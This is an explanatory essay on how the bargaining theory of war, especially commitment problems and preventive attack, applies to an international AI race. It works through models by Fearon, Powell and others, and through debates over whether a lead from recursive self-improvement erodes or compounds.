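# Whether a lead in AI erodes or compounds, and whose promises then cannot be trusted

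## What is a commitment problem, and why does an AI lead raise one?

A commitment problem arises when two sides would both gain from a deal, but one of them will later have the power and the incentive to break it, so the other does not accept it now. Political scientists use the idea to explain wars between states that would both have done better by settling. In the usual case, a powerful state faces a challenger that grows stronger every year. The challenger would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody can hold it to that promise, so the powerful state considers attacking while it still expects to win.

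Competition in artificial intelligence (AI) fits that story well if one country is some months ahead and another is catching up. But AI systems now do part of the research that produces better AI systems, and if each improvement speeds up the next, the leading country could pull further ahead. In that case, nobody could rely on the leader's promises, and the country behind would be the one with a reason to act early.

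### Why some deal should beat a war

The theory starts from the fact that war destroys lives and wealth. Whatever division of the spoils a war ends in, both sides would have done better to agree on it without fighting. James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, argued that most accounts of why rational states fight don't address this puzzle. They explain why war might look attractive to a leader, but they need to show what kept the two sides from finding a settlement that both preferred.

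A small example shows why such a settlement should exist. States A and B dispute a prize worth 1 in total, say a stretch of territory, which they can divide however they like. If they fight, A takes everything with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and each bears a cost of 0.1. A side's *war value* is the share of the prize it expects from fighting, which is its chance of winning minus its cost, or zero if that is negative. A's war value is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, and B's is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. A will refuse any split that gives it less than 0.5, and B will refuse any split that gives A more than 0.7, because that leaves B less than 0.3. Both sides prefer any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 to war. The range is 0.2 wide, which equals their combined cost of fighting.

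In Fearon's general version, A wins with probability *p* and the costs are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, so the bargaining range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. If A would win with probability 0.85 and each side's costs are 0.1, the range runs from 0.75 to 0.95. B gets little, but still more than it could expect from a war. A lopsided balance of power moves the range without closing it, so a lead in AI that stayed constant would give neither side a reason to fight.

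Fearon's cost terms measure the costs of war relative to what the winner gains, so two states with little to win from each other have high costs in this sense even if a war would do little damage. A very large prize, such as lasting military superiority, therefore narrows the bargaining range unless the expected damage grows along with it.

The result assumes that both sides recognise that there is some true probability of victory, even if their estimates of it differ, that neither has a taste for gambling, and that they can divide the prize. Some prizes can't be divided, but Robert Powell pointed out in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that A and B could then draw lots for the whole prize at odds of 0.6 to 0.4. Each would have the same chance of winning as in a war, without the losses from fighting. But the loser of the draw may refuse to hand the prize over, which is already a commitment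 problem.

Fearon gives two main explanations for why rational states fight. The first is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and has reasons to mislead. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russian estimate by explaining how it planned to win, because doing so might have spoiled the plan. The second explanation is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even when both sides know everything about each other.

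### Why the deal may not last

No court can enforce agreements between great powers the way courts enforce contracts within a country, so a split of the prize holds only while both sides prefer it to fighting. In the example, this is not a problem as long as the odds don't change, because a split that gives A 0.6 of the prize will suit both sides next year as well as this year.

Now suppose both sides know that A's chance of winning will rise from 0.6 to 0.8 next year. The range of acceptable splits will move from 0.5–0.7 up to 0.7–0.9, and B's war value will drop from 0.3 to 0.1. To keep B from attacking this year, A offers B a permanent 0.35 of the prize. Both sides would do better under this deal than in a war now, whose winner would settle the division permanently. A would get 0.65 instead of 0.5, and B would get 0.35 instead of 0.3. But next year A will be able to get 0.7 by fighting.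 B can work out today that A will then demand more than the agreed 0.65, and that B will have to give way because it will be too weak to do better in a war.

A can try to compensate B by conceding more this year, before the odds change. But A cannot concede more than everything there is to share this year. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, showed that if the shift is large and fast enough, even the most the strengthening side can credibly offer is too little.

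As Fearon stressed, B fears the peace that it will have to accept once A is stronger, not necessarily a later attack. The argument does not depend on bad faith or suspicion. A may be sincere this year, and B may understand A's motives perfectly, but A will still have the same incentive next year. Reassurance about intentions therefore does not remove the problem, although doubts about them can make it worse.

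Fearon illustrates the problem with July 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia, in principle, had reason to promise restraint in the Balkans to avoid a war while it was still relatively weak, but such a promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Fearon did not claim that this alone caused the First World War, but he thought it made Berlin much more willing to risk war, and that the same was probably true in other cases.

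### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

A *preventive attack* is the use of force, sabotage or cyberattacks to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, which is what B is tempted to do in the example. In a *pre-emptive attack*, the attacker believes a fight is close and wants the advantage of striking first.

Fearon compared the pre-emptive case to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than face each other in a gunfight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. This problem can arise without any shift in power over time. Suppose each side again loses 0.1 by fighting, and A wins with probability 0.75 if it strikes first and 0.45 if B does. A will then hold back only if it gets at least 0.65 of the prize, and B only if it gets at least 0.45. Together they need 1.1, but the prize is 1, so no split can satisfy both. Making forces harder to destroy by surprise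 would ease this problem. The preventive problem can remain even when striking first carries no advantage, because B's problem is the coming shift in power. Fearon judged preventive motives to have been more common and more important in history than pre-emptive ones.

### Being ahead and gaining ground

The *leader* is the side that is ahead in AI now, and the *laggard* is the side that is behind. They keep these names even if their positions later change. The *rising side* is the one whose relative power is expected to grow over time, and the *declining side* is the one whose relative power is expected to fall. Either the leader or the laggard may be the rising side.

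A state can be ahead and still be gaining, as A was in the worked example, where it also had the better odds to begin with. This is easy to miss because in the usual story of a strong state and its challenger, the stronger state is the one declining. "Declining" is also a relative term. A country whose AI systems improve quickly every year is still the declining side if its rival's improve faster.

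A leader could become the rising side through *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, so that progress leads to further progress. The idea dates back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design still better machines, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term very broadly, including cases where people still do almost all of the work, cases where AI does all of it, and cases where the gains soon fizzle out.

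The extreme case is an *intelligence explosion*, which Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. The group, which includes academics and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, cites figures that Anthropic reported about itself. In March 2026, AI systems carried out 1% of the company's research and development with only broad human supervision, and by August they carried out 26%. Chan and colleagues judge that the resulting productivity gains have not reached the level needed to trigger an explosion, but they think newer systems are probably getting close.

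The *time lag* is how many months the laggard needs to reach what the leader can do today. The *capability gap* is how much more the leader can do than the laggard at a given moment. If both sides make the same advances six months apart, the time lag stays at six months however fast they go, but the capability gap grows with their speed. Chan and colleagues estimate that, after full automation of AI research, the pace of progress could rise tenfold within about a year and a half, provided that returns to research effort hold up and no other bottleneck appears. At that pace, a laggard six months behind would be missing advances that would take five years at today's pace. Ord likewise argues that recursive self-improvement would widen the capability gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

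The most extreme lead is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a *decisive strategic advantage*, one large enough to permit complete world domination. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the effective altruist discussion site EA Forum, adds that whether a lead is large enough depends on circumstances. A technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction. Even an enormous technical lead can fall short of a decisive strategic advantage.

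### Why the direction of the lead matters

A laggard can worry about a decisive strategic advantage without being sure that one is coming. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace, and that this prospect could give rivals an incentive to take or threaten "preemptive action". Most of what they mean is preventive in the terms set out above, since the rivals would be acting against a strength that the leader does not yet have. A shorter version for policymakers, GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, recommends that governments prepare measures including international agreements to pace AI progress and tools for verifying them.

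Some proposals would have a leading state use a temporary AI lead to build a security agreement with its rivals. A rival's response will depend on how it expects the lead to change. A rival that expects to catch up in two years has a reason to wait for better terms, while one that expects to fall further behind has a reason to settle soon, but also a reason to doubt that the leader will honour the agreement once the gap has grown.

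A lead can follow two broad paths. An *eroding lead* shrinks as the laggard catches up. The leader is then the declining side, and the laggard cannot bind itself to keep its promises later, as in the story of the powerful state and its challenger. A *compounding lead* widens because being ahead speeds further progress, and it can widen in capability even while the time lag stays the same. The leader is then the rising side, and the laggard has reason to distrust the leader's promises. The question is which path AI is on and what each side would want to do about it.

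## Does the theory of war under shifting power depend on who is ahead?

The mathematics of the commitment problem does not require the declining side to be the stronger one. The same models can be applied to a laggard that is falling further behind, but the results differ because a weak side has less to gain from fighting.

### The most that a rising side can offer

Fearon modelled preventive war as two sides bargaining each year over a new prize. The rising side proposes a division, and the declining side either accepts it or goes to war. There can be only one war, because the winner decides every later division. In the simplest version, power shifts once, between the first and second years, then stays fixed.

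From the second year on, the rising side gives the declining side only its reduced war value, whatever the two agreed before. The most the rising side can add is all of the first year's prize. The declining side fights if a war now is worth more to it than that prize followed by its reduced war value in every later year.

Fearon pointed out that the declining side also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight in the second year rather than accept larger demands, its bargaining position would not weaken, and it would not need to fight in the first year. But once the second year comes, it will do better by conceding, and the rising side knows this.

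Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, found the same mechanism in models of coups, civil wars and party politics. In one of these models, which Fearon built to explain long civil wars, the government is strong in most periods and weak in a few. The rebels fight when it is weak, because it will probably be strong again in the next period and will then take back whatever it conceded. The rebels are usually the weaker party, not a dominant power facing a rising challenger, and they fight because their odds are unusually good and about to get worse.

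### A simplified condition for war

Suppose the prize is worth 1 each year. The declining side would win a war with probability *p*, and fighting would reduce its payoff by *d* in that year and every later one, so its yearly war value *w* is *p* − *d* (never below zero). This value is *w*<sub>1</sub> now and *w*<sub>2</sub> after the shift. Both sides care somewhat less about next year than about this year, and δ is the weight they put on next year. The year after that counts δ², and so on, so an income of 1 every year, starting now, is worth 1/(1 − δ) in total. With δ = 0.9, the total is 10.

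A war now is worth *w*<sub>1</sub>/(1 − δ) to the declining side. The best peace it can get is worth 1 this year plus *w*<sub>2</sub> in each later year, or 1 + δ*w*<sub>2</sub>/(1 − δ) in total. It fights if the war is worth more, and multiplying both totals by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ(*w*<sub>1</sub> − *w*<sub>2</sub>) > (1 − δ)(1 − *w*<sub>1</sub>).

The left-hand side is what the declining side loses, from next year on, by letting the shift happen. The right-hand side is the most the rising side can give the declining side this year beyond what it could have had by fighting. War follows if the loss exceeds this compensation.

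This condition is a simplification that neither Fearon nor Powell writes in this form. It matches Fearon's inequality exactly if one spreads the single cost of war in his model over all later years. Powell's later chapter on commitment problems, in which the rising side also makes all the offers, contains an inequality of the same form. He adds that war is more likely in a lean year, when the rising side has less to hand over.

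### A declining leader and a declining laggard

With δ = 0.9 and *d* = 0.1, a leader that would win a war with probability 0.7 has a war value of 0.6 a year, so a war now is worth 6 in total. Peace is worth at most 1 + 9*w*<sub>2</sub>, which is less than 6 if *w*<sub>2</sub> is below about 0.556, or a winning chance of about 0.656. The leader therefore fights to prevent a fall of more than about 0.044 in its chance of winning, even though after a fall just over that size it would still be the favourite by almost two to one.

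A laggard with a 0.3 chance of winning has a war value of 0.2, and fighting now is worth 2 to it. Peace is worth less than 2 only if the laggard's chance of winning will fall below about 0.211. The laggard therefore fights if its chance will fall by more than about 0.089, which is twice the leader's threshold and almost a third of the laggard's current chance.

For a laggard with a 0.2 chance of winning, a war now is worth 1 in total. The rising side can give it this year's whole prize, which is also worth 1, so the laggard does no better by fighting even if it gets nothing in later years. In this model, a laggard whose chance of winning is 0.2 or lower never fights, however steep its decline.

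The leader has the lower threshold because it is harder to compensate. It could already get 0.6 by force, so the most generous concession would add 0.4. For the laggard at 0.3, the same concession would add 0.8.

So the direction of the shift determines whose promise can't be trusted, and the present level of power determines whether the other side attacks because of it. If a lead in AI also brings better odds in a war, which it may not, an eroding lead gives the motive to attack to the leader, who is more likely to win. A compounding lead gives it to the side that is behind and more likely to lose, and the motive disappears if that side waits until its chance of winning has dropped to 0.2.

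Higher costs of war can also restrain a leader. A side never fights if its chance of winning is at or below *d* + (1 − δ), where *d* is the yearly cost of fighting. If that cost were 0.6 instead of 0.1, even a leader with a 0.7 chance of winning would accept any decline rather than fight.

A faster shift, however, makes both sides readier to fight. A weight of 0.9 on next year corresponds to roughly 0.99 on next month. If power shifts within a month, the rising side has only one month's prize to offer before the shift. A leader with a 0.7 chance of winning then fights if that chance would fall by more than about 0.004, and a laggard with a 0.3 chance fights if it would fall by more than about 0.008. The leader's threshold is still half the laggard's, but both are so small that the difference hardly matters. Only a laggard with a winning chance of 0.11 or less would still accept a fall of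 any size. For very fast shifts, then, the theory depends much less on who is ahead.

### How much the result owes to the assumptions

In the simplified condition, the rising side makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer each year, so it keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting. In Powell's articles of 2004 and 2006, the declining side makes the offers. It has to offer the rising side only that side's war value, and it keeps the savings. Peace is then worth more to the declining side, so it takes a larger shift in power to cause a war. The table compares the three versions, again with δ = 0.9 and *d* = 0.1. All figures refer to the declining side's chance of winning.

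| Version | Fall over which a leader at 0.7 fights | Fall over which a laggard at 0.3 fights | Chance at or below which no fall leads to war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising side makes the offers (simplified condition) | 0.044 | 0.089 | 0.20 |
| Declining side makes the offers, war destroys a tenth of the prize (Powell, 2006) | 0.157 | 0.201 | 0.21 |
| Declining side makes the offers, war costs each side 0.1 (Powell, 2004) | 0.244 | 0.289 | 0.29 |

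The leader's threshold is lower in every version, but the right to make the offers matters more than who is ahead. Depending on who has that right, the leader's threshold ranges from 0.044 to as much as 0.244, while the gap between the leader and the laggard stays at about 0.044. In the last version, a laggard with a 0.3 chance of winning fights only if it is about to lose almost all of that chance. Real negotiations probably fall between the extremes, since neither side can usually dictate terms.

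The larger figures come from Powell's general condition, under which peace fails if the amount the rising side can secure by force grows, from one period to the next, by more than the two sides save by not fighting. In the 2004 version with a declining leader, the prizes from all years are worth 10 in total. The leader can secure 6 by fighting and the laggard 2, so peace saves 2. For peace to fail, the amount the laggard can secure by fighting, discounted to today, would have to rise from 2 to more than 4, which requires its chance of winning to jump from 0.3 to above 0.544. When both sides are very patient, with δ close to 1, the condition in the 2006 article becomes the same for leader and laggard. Each fights if its chance of winning would otherwise fall by more than about 0.11, provided the laggard has that much to lose.

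All of these versions assume that a war settles the contest for good. A cyberattack that sets back a rival's AI programme by a year only delays the shift in power, though it may cause far smaller losses than a war. The thresholds above apply to attacks that would end the competition, and are little help in assessing limited sabotage.

The models also take the shift in power as given. Powell doubted that shifts large enough to satisfy his condition are common. In his 2004 article he recalled his earlier judgment that differences in states' economic growth change the military balance too slowly to cause war in this way, though he conceded that plausible values are hard to find for such simple models. In the later chapter he added that a side expecting to decline can spend more of its income on arms to offset part of the shift. Recursive self-improvement could shift power faster than ordinary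 growth does, but only if better AI turns into military power at a similar speed.

### Can the rising side pay more than this year's prize?

The argument depends heavily on the limit on today's concession. Krainin, Ramsay and Wang object in *War with Sovereign Debt* that a rising state could borrow against its future gains and give the money to its rival. In their example, the rising state values next year's prize at 0.95 of this year's, a war costs half of one year's prize, and the state would win with probability 0.5 after the shift. What it could then secure by force is worth about nine times today's prize, so a model that counts only today's prize leaves out most of what is available for a settlement.

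In the worked case above, a modest loan would be enough. If the leader's chance of winning is going to fall from 0.7 to 0.6, a war now is worth 6 to it and the best peace is worth 5.5. The rising side could close that gap by borrowing half a year's prize, and it could repay the loan from the 0.5 it would later receive each year.

Krainin and colleagues still find that borrowing prevents only some wars. Interest rates may be too high, and lenders may hold back because a state may be unable to repay them if its expected rise does not happen. Krainin and colleagues conclude that, among shifts of the same average size, the unlikely but extreme ones are the most dangerous, and they give a nuclear weapons programme as an example. A possible intelligence explosion would be a shift of this kind. It is also hard to see who could lend enough to compensate a great power for a lasting loss of military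 superiority.

Powell notes that outside aid to the rising side would have the same effect as a loan. Fearon mentions another way out, in which the rising side gives up some of the sources of its new strength. That would mean bargaining over power itself, which raises its own problems.

### Slow decline and the cost of standing still

A single-step shift in power poorly represents a rivalry that lasts for years. Krainin (2015) derived a condition for war that covers longer shifts and found that slow changes in power can cause a preventive war if they persist, though the war may come only after some delay.

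A calculation similar to the models above shows how small shifts in power can together cause a war. Suppose the declining side makes the offers, which is the arrangement more favourable to peace, and the discount factor δ is 0.99 a month. The leader's chance of winning falls by 0.02 a month for thirty months, from 0.7 to 0.1. A single fall would have to be about ten times as large as one of these steps to cause a war. But the rising side can wait thirty months, even with no share of the prize, and then secure 0.8 a month by force. Discounted to today, that is worth about 0.59 a month, which leaves the leader at most 0.41. The leader could get 0.6 by fighting now, so peace cannot last all thirty months.

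A laggard whose chance of winning falls from 0.3 to zero over the same thirty months could get 0.2 by fighting. The rising side can eventually secure 0.9 a month, worth about 0.67 today, which leaves up to 0.33 for the laggard, more than it would get from war. Peace is not guaranteed, but a slow decline need not end in war for the laggard, even though it must for the leader.

A rivalry can also lead to war without any shift in power. In his 2006 article, Powell points out that most models treat war as costly but armaments as free. If each side has to spend heavily every year to deter the other, a war that eliminates the rival also eliminates that expense. If war is worth 0.6 to one side and 0.2 to the other, peace saves 0.2 a year. When the two sides together spend more than that on deterrence, and the winner of a war could stop spending, no division of what remains satisfies both. In 1953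 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. A steady lead in AI is therefore safe only if the rivals can keep it steady without spending too much.

### Who starts wars, the challenger or the declining leader?

Political scientists have long disagreed about which side starts the wars that accompany large shifts in power. A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler, who developed *power transition theory*, argued that a rising state starts a war once it has roughly caught up, if it resents the international order that the dominant state has shaped to suit itself. Dale Copeland argued that the dominant state attacks when it expects a deep decline and still has the military advantage.

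Levy argues in *Preventive War* that a stronger state may use force against a challenger that is not about to overtake it, because even a limited shift in power weakens the stronger state's bargaining position. The simplified condition gives the same result, since the leader at 0.7 would fight rather than let its chance fall to 0.65. Levy adds that a state with preventive motives may try to provoke its rival into starting the war, as German leaders did in 1914 when they waited for Russia to mobilise first. So a record of who attacked first doesn't always show which side wanted the war.

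The bargaining models support Copeland and Levy, because in them a rising side gains by waiting and has no reason to attack. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, regard this as a weakness of the models, since weak and rising states have gone to war, including Germany and Japan in the Second World War. They fault earlier explanations for taking economic growth as given and ask why such a state would expect its situation to get worse.

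Part of the disagreement may come from different meanings of "rising". Power transition theory looks at a state that has been catching up, often for decades, while the bargaining models consider only how power is expected to change. In those models, a challenger that has grown for thirty years but now expects its rivals to cut off its growth is the declining side, and it may attack for the same reason as a declining leader. This would reconcile some cases with the models, but a challenger that attacks while expecting to keep gaining would still contradict them. Krainin's result also brings the two traditions closer, because it allows the gradual shifts of power transition theory to cause war through a commitment problem.

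The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon cites, held that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, not a war of conquest. If he was right, declining sides started most of these wars, but his claim does not establish whether they were also the stronger sides at the time.

### What statistical tests can show

The preventive motive is hard to test across many cases because the theory concerns what governments expect, while the available data record the power that states actually had. The two can differ most in the cases that matter, because a successful preventive attack stops the shift that the attacker feared, and that shift then never appears in the data. Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, therefore built a statistical model of governments' expectations, so that they could relate war to the shift that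 governments foresaw instead of the one that followed.

In the later chapter, Powell judged that the strongest statistical evidence for the mechanism came from American state politics. Rui de Figueiredo studied when state legislators give the governor a line-item veto. This power lets the governor strike single items from a budget, which makes it harder for the next majority to change course. Fiscal conservatives were more likely to propose the veto where they were politically weak and unlikely to keep control of the legislature. Like the rebels in Fearon's model, they were usually the weaker side and acted while they were temporarily strong. But a change of a few seats can transfer control of a legislature overnight, and Powell warned that this evidence has limited relevance where no strong institution defines who holds power.

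The evidence from armed conflict is less direct. Fearon and David Laitin drew 30 cases at random from the 139 civil wars that had begun since 1945 and studied each in detail. Changes in foreign support for one side often coincided with the end of a war, and most of these changes did not seem to result from events in the war itself. This fits the idea that sudden shifts in power affect whether fighting continues, but it is evidence about how wars end and is of little use for predicting whether a state will start one to prevent its own decline.

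To test whether leaders and laggards behave differently, a study would have to compare strong and weak states that expect the same fall in their chance of winning. If the models are right, the strong states should attack more often and the weakest almost never. A study that pools all declining states could find only a small average effect even if the preventive motive were powerful among leaders.

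## What makes a technological lead grow or shrink?

Whether a lead in AI erodes or compounds depends on how much each side's progress speeds up its later progress, and on how much the trailing side can copy.

### How much progress fits into a time lag?

Suppose the laggard is always four months behind. If capability doubles every four months, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2. If progress then speeds up until capability doubles every month, the same four months contain four doublings, and the leader is ahead by a factor of 16. To return to a factor of 2, the laggard would have to cut its lag to one month.

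Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) compares the time lag between projects with the length of the *takeoff*, the period in which machine intelligence goes from roughly human level to far above it. If the takeoff lasts only days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before any other begins, even if the next one is only a few months behind. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably be going through it at the same time, and none may ever be far ahead. A takeoff of months or years could produce either outcome. The lag has varied in earlier technology races. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States, but the United States launched its first satellite only about four months after the Soviet Union.

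Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) that the takeoff would probably be slow, meaning that the world economy would double over four years before it first doubled within one year. Even a four-year doubling would be far faster than today's growth. He reasoned that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI system, someone will build a slightly worse one, which will already have transformed the world. The most advanced system would then have rivals almost as good, and its owner would be unlikely to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

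Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, disagreed in *Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to Decisive Strategic Advantage* (2019) and restated his argument in a later discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. He suggested that over the last century or so, a military 20 or perhaps 40 years ahead in technology could have beaten a much larger one. If technology advanced a hundred times faster than it does now, a six-month lead would be equivalent to a 50-year lead today.

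These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because Christiano argues that progress will be continuous, while Kokotajlo's argument is about how fast it will be. In the example above, capability never jumps, yet the leader ends up ahead by a factor of 16. Christiano's rivals are "almost as good" only if they lag by much less time than capability takes to double. Kokotajlo's argument depends on the lag staying at about six months while everything else speeds up, but a laggard that can copy quickly might shorten it.

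### Growth that feeds on its own level

Under ordinary exponential growth, being larger does not make a country grow faster. If the US economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow at the same rate, it will still be eight times the size in a century. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson supposes that AI and robots can do both mental and physical work. A country could then turn output into more labour, which produces more output, so its growth rate would rise as its economy grew. Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth by much.

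He illustrates the idea with the equation

Y(t) = Y<sub>0</sub>/(1 − kY<sub>0</sub>t),

where Y<sub>0</sub> is the starting size, t is time and k is a constant. At any moment the growth rate is k times the current size. Suppose the leader starts at 2 and the laggard at 1, with k = 0.05 and time in years.

| Year | Leader's size | Leader's growth rate | Laggard's size | Laggard's growth rate | Ratio |
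|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10% | 1 | 5% | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 20% | 1.33 | 6.7% | 3 |
| 9 | 20 | 100% | 1.82 | 9.1% | 11 |

The laggard's growth is accelerating too, but the ratio of the leader's size to the laggard's rises from 2 to 11 in nine years. The time lag stays at exactly ten years, with the laggard reaching size 2 in year 10, size 4 in year 15 and size 20 in year 19. The lag is constant whenever both sides follow the same growth law and each side's growth depends only on its own size, because the laggard then repeats the leader's path later. The lag can change only if something else differs between the two sides, such as access to computer chips or the ability to copy.

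The formula cannot hold for long, since it makes the leader infinitely large in year 10. Suppose growth stops at a ceiling of 20. The leader reaches it in year 9 and the laggard in year 19, and over those ten years the ratio between them falls from 11 to 1. So a lead can compound for years and then disappear. Davidson suggests that a leader could make such a lead permanent by claiming new resources while it is ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that took control of the solar system would stay far richer even after its rivals had caught up in technology. He leaves open whether a leader could claim more than its share of the world economy.

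Davidson then raises four objections to the idea that a leader could outgrow everyone else in this way. The first is trade. Countries that trade with each other grow as a bloc, so if the United States had a quarter of world output and cut itself off, the other three quarters could outgrow it. The argument therefore works only for a country or bloc with more than half of world output. The United States and its allies already have that much, and Davidson thinks a lead in AI could plausibly lift the United States alone above half. For comparison, Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution.

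His second objection is that no country is self-sufficient. The United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about chipmaking machines before it could make advanced chips alone. Davidson does not find this decisive. If cutting off trade cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, a country with more than half of the total would still have more than half. If output could later double in a year or less, the loss would not last long. Such a country might not even need to cut off trade, since it could use the threat to negotiate terms that preserved its lead.

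### How much can the laggard copy?

Davidson finds his third objection, diffusion, the most convincing. A leader has to discover new technology, while a laggard can study what already exists. In the twentieth century, Japan and China grew much faster than the United States by adopting technologies developed elsewhere. In AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. Even OpenAI's announcement of o1, a model that performs better when given more computing power to work through a problem, made it easier for others to build similar systems.

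A small model shows how much copying can do. Let R be the leader's capability divided by the laggard's, and let copying add m(R − 1) to the laggard's growth rate. Copying adds nothing when the two are level, and it adds more the further behind the laggard is. If the leader's own growth rate exceeds the laggard's by a constant g, the ratio stops changing when copying makes up the whole difference, at

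R = 1 + g/m.

If g is 1, meaning 100 percentage points a year, and m is 2, the ratio settles at 1.5. If secrecy cuts m to 0.2, the ratio settles at 6, which is four times as large. The lead still stops growing eventually, because a wider gap gives the laggard more to copy.

When growth feeds on itself, g rises, and the ratio depends on how fast copying is relative to research. Suppose research speeds up a hundredfold, so that g rises from 1 to 100. If copying speeds up just as much, m rises from 2 to 200 and the ratio still settles at 1.5. If copying speeds up only tenfold, the ratio settles at 6, and if copying does not speed up at all, at 51.

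Davidson expects a lot of diffusion unless a government acts to prevent it. American AI companies could earn a great deal by selling their systems abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. German companies, for example, might use American AI to build better robots in German factories, and those robots would build the next generation there. To stop this, the US government would have to forbid sales that make American companies and the country richer.

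His fourth objection is that outgrowing others would set a precedent. If 51 of 100 equally rich people form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. This is another commitment problem, since the 26 cannot easily promise not to break away. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc of countries together, and that within a single country the government could stop a faction from splitting off.

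Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He thinks the most likely route is for the United States and its allies to outgrow authoritarian countries by extending their existing export controls on AI chips. A single company would be better coordinated than a country, but it would need to acquire physical capital extremely fast. If it started with $1 trillion of physical capital, it would have to double that amount every month for nine months to exceed the roughly $400 trillion that the rest of the world owns.

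In the LessWrong discussion, Kokotajlo replied that diffusion would slow even without any such effort. People leak, spy and take products apart at human speed, even if AI systems are developing new products a hundred times faster. Once AI systems did the research, no human researchers would know the important secrets, and rivals could not place a human spy among the researchers. He thought it would be easier to stop AI systems from leaking than to stop a whole industry of people, and that a leader far enough ahead would be much harder to hack.

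Davidson agreed that spying and hacking would decline, but he guessed that they account for only a small part of diffusion, and that selling and publishing matter more. He also saw no reason why AI should speed up invention more than copying, since a copier starts with clues about how the product works. The two turned out to have different laggards in mind. Kokotajlo was thinking of human engineers studying the work of far superior machines, and Davidson of a country whose own AI was only somewhat worse than the leader's.

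They then considered a six-month lag during an intelligence explosion like the one in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo helped write. Davidson estimated that the leader would be ahead by about six orders of magnitude in effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. He accepted that a laggard so far behind might copy too slowly to keep up. But he expected the explosion to end, after which the laggard would soon have AI about as good as the leader's. If building factories and robots took many more years, the laggard would have time to catch up. Kokotajlo expected the industrial growth to start earlier and go faster.

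Both were extrapolating from an imagined scenario, so the exchange clarifies their disagreement but doesn't settle it. Kokotajlo's point about secrecy is strong for methods that never leave the laboratory, but weaker for a company that sells access to its models, because rivals can train their own systems on those models' answers.

### Will AI research keep accelerating?

A fixed time lag produces a widening gap only while progress keeps speeding up. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI could speed up its own progress without any growth in human labour or computing power, which they call a *self-sustaining acceleration*. In their model it happens if three quantities multiplied together exceed 1:

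- the *return to research*, or the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%;
- the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capability rises by 1%;
- the percentage by which AI capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%.

Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less computing power to train a model of a given capability. If each improvement in efficiency leads to a proportionally smaller one, progress slows unless people add more researchers or chips. Completely automating research is therefore not enough to make progress accelerate, contrary to what I. J. Good assumed. If AI systems did all the research and their effort grew in exact proportion to algorithmic efficiency, progress would accelerate only if the return to research were above 1, meaning that a 1% increase in research effort raised efficiency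 by more than 1%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the return is about 1, which is at that boundary. They rely on one estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, and on a rough assumption that research effort has also been tripling. Other estimates of efficiency growth range from 2.5 times a year, for the first stage of training at the largest scales, to 10 times a year, for the whole development process. If research effort triples each year, these figures imply returns of about 0.8 and 2.1. Research effort may now be growing faster than that, which would lower all of these returns.

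The second quantity, the effect of better AI on research effort, is the least known, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate how large it would have to be for an acceleration to sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI systems. With a return of 1, each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by at least 15%. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive, after the company's models had gained about 16 points since early 2025. That is 9% a point, and reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold gain over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

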